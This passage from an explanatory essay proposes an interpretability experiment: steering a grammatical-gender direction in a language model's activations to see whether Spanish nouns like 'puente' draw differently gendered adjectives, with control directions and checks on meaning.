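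*Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) is the closest study of ordinary nouns. The researchers altered the weights of six models to make them favour a different German article, such as *die* instead of *der*. A change trained for one combination of gender and grammatical case often affected articles in other combinations too. The researchers conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised links between articles and their contexts, not only on a general rule. So a change that makes a model write *die* may have altered its choice of article without altering anything we would call the noun's gender.

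A test with adjectives would need to guard against this. It could work as follows:

1. Find a gender direction in an open model using Spanish nouns for objects only. If the training nouns included "uncle" and "aunt", the direction might represent men and women.
2. Check that the change affects grammar in general. With the signal for *puente* switched to feminine, the model should prefer *la* and the feminine forms of adjectives and pronouns.
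3. Generate 50 lists of adjectives for each new noun with the signal set to masculine, and 50 with it set to feminine.
4. Reduce the adjectives to dictionary forms and translate them, then apply a classifier trained on ordinary descriptions. Compare its scores for the two versions of each noun.
5. Repeat the process with a random direction of the same size, and with one for a different grammatical property, such as singular and plural.

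Because the researcher compares the same noun, *puente*, under different settings, the usual differences between masculine and feminine nouns can't affect the result. If the classifier's "masculine" score were consistently higher with the masculine setting, and the control directions had no such effect, the gender signal would be influencing the model's choice of adjectives.

A researcher would still need to check that the change hadn't altered the noun's meaning. Amini and colleagues warn that interventions on activations often can't guarantee that only the intended property changes. The researcher could ask the altered model what a *puente* is for, or have it translate the word. If the model no longer treated *puente* as a bridge, the researcher could conclude little from a change in the adjectives.

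If the articles changed but the adjectives didn't, that would be fairly strong evidence against a link through that signal. If neither changed, the intervention probably failed, since later layers could recover the gender from the word *puente*, which would still be in the prompt.
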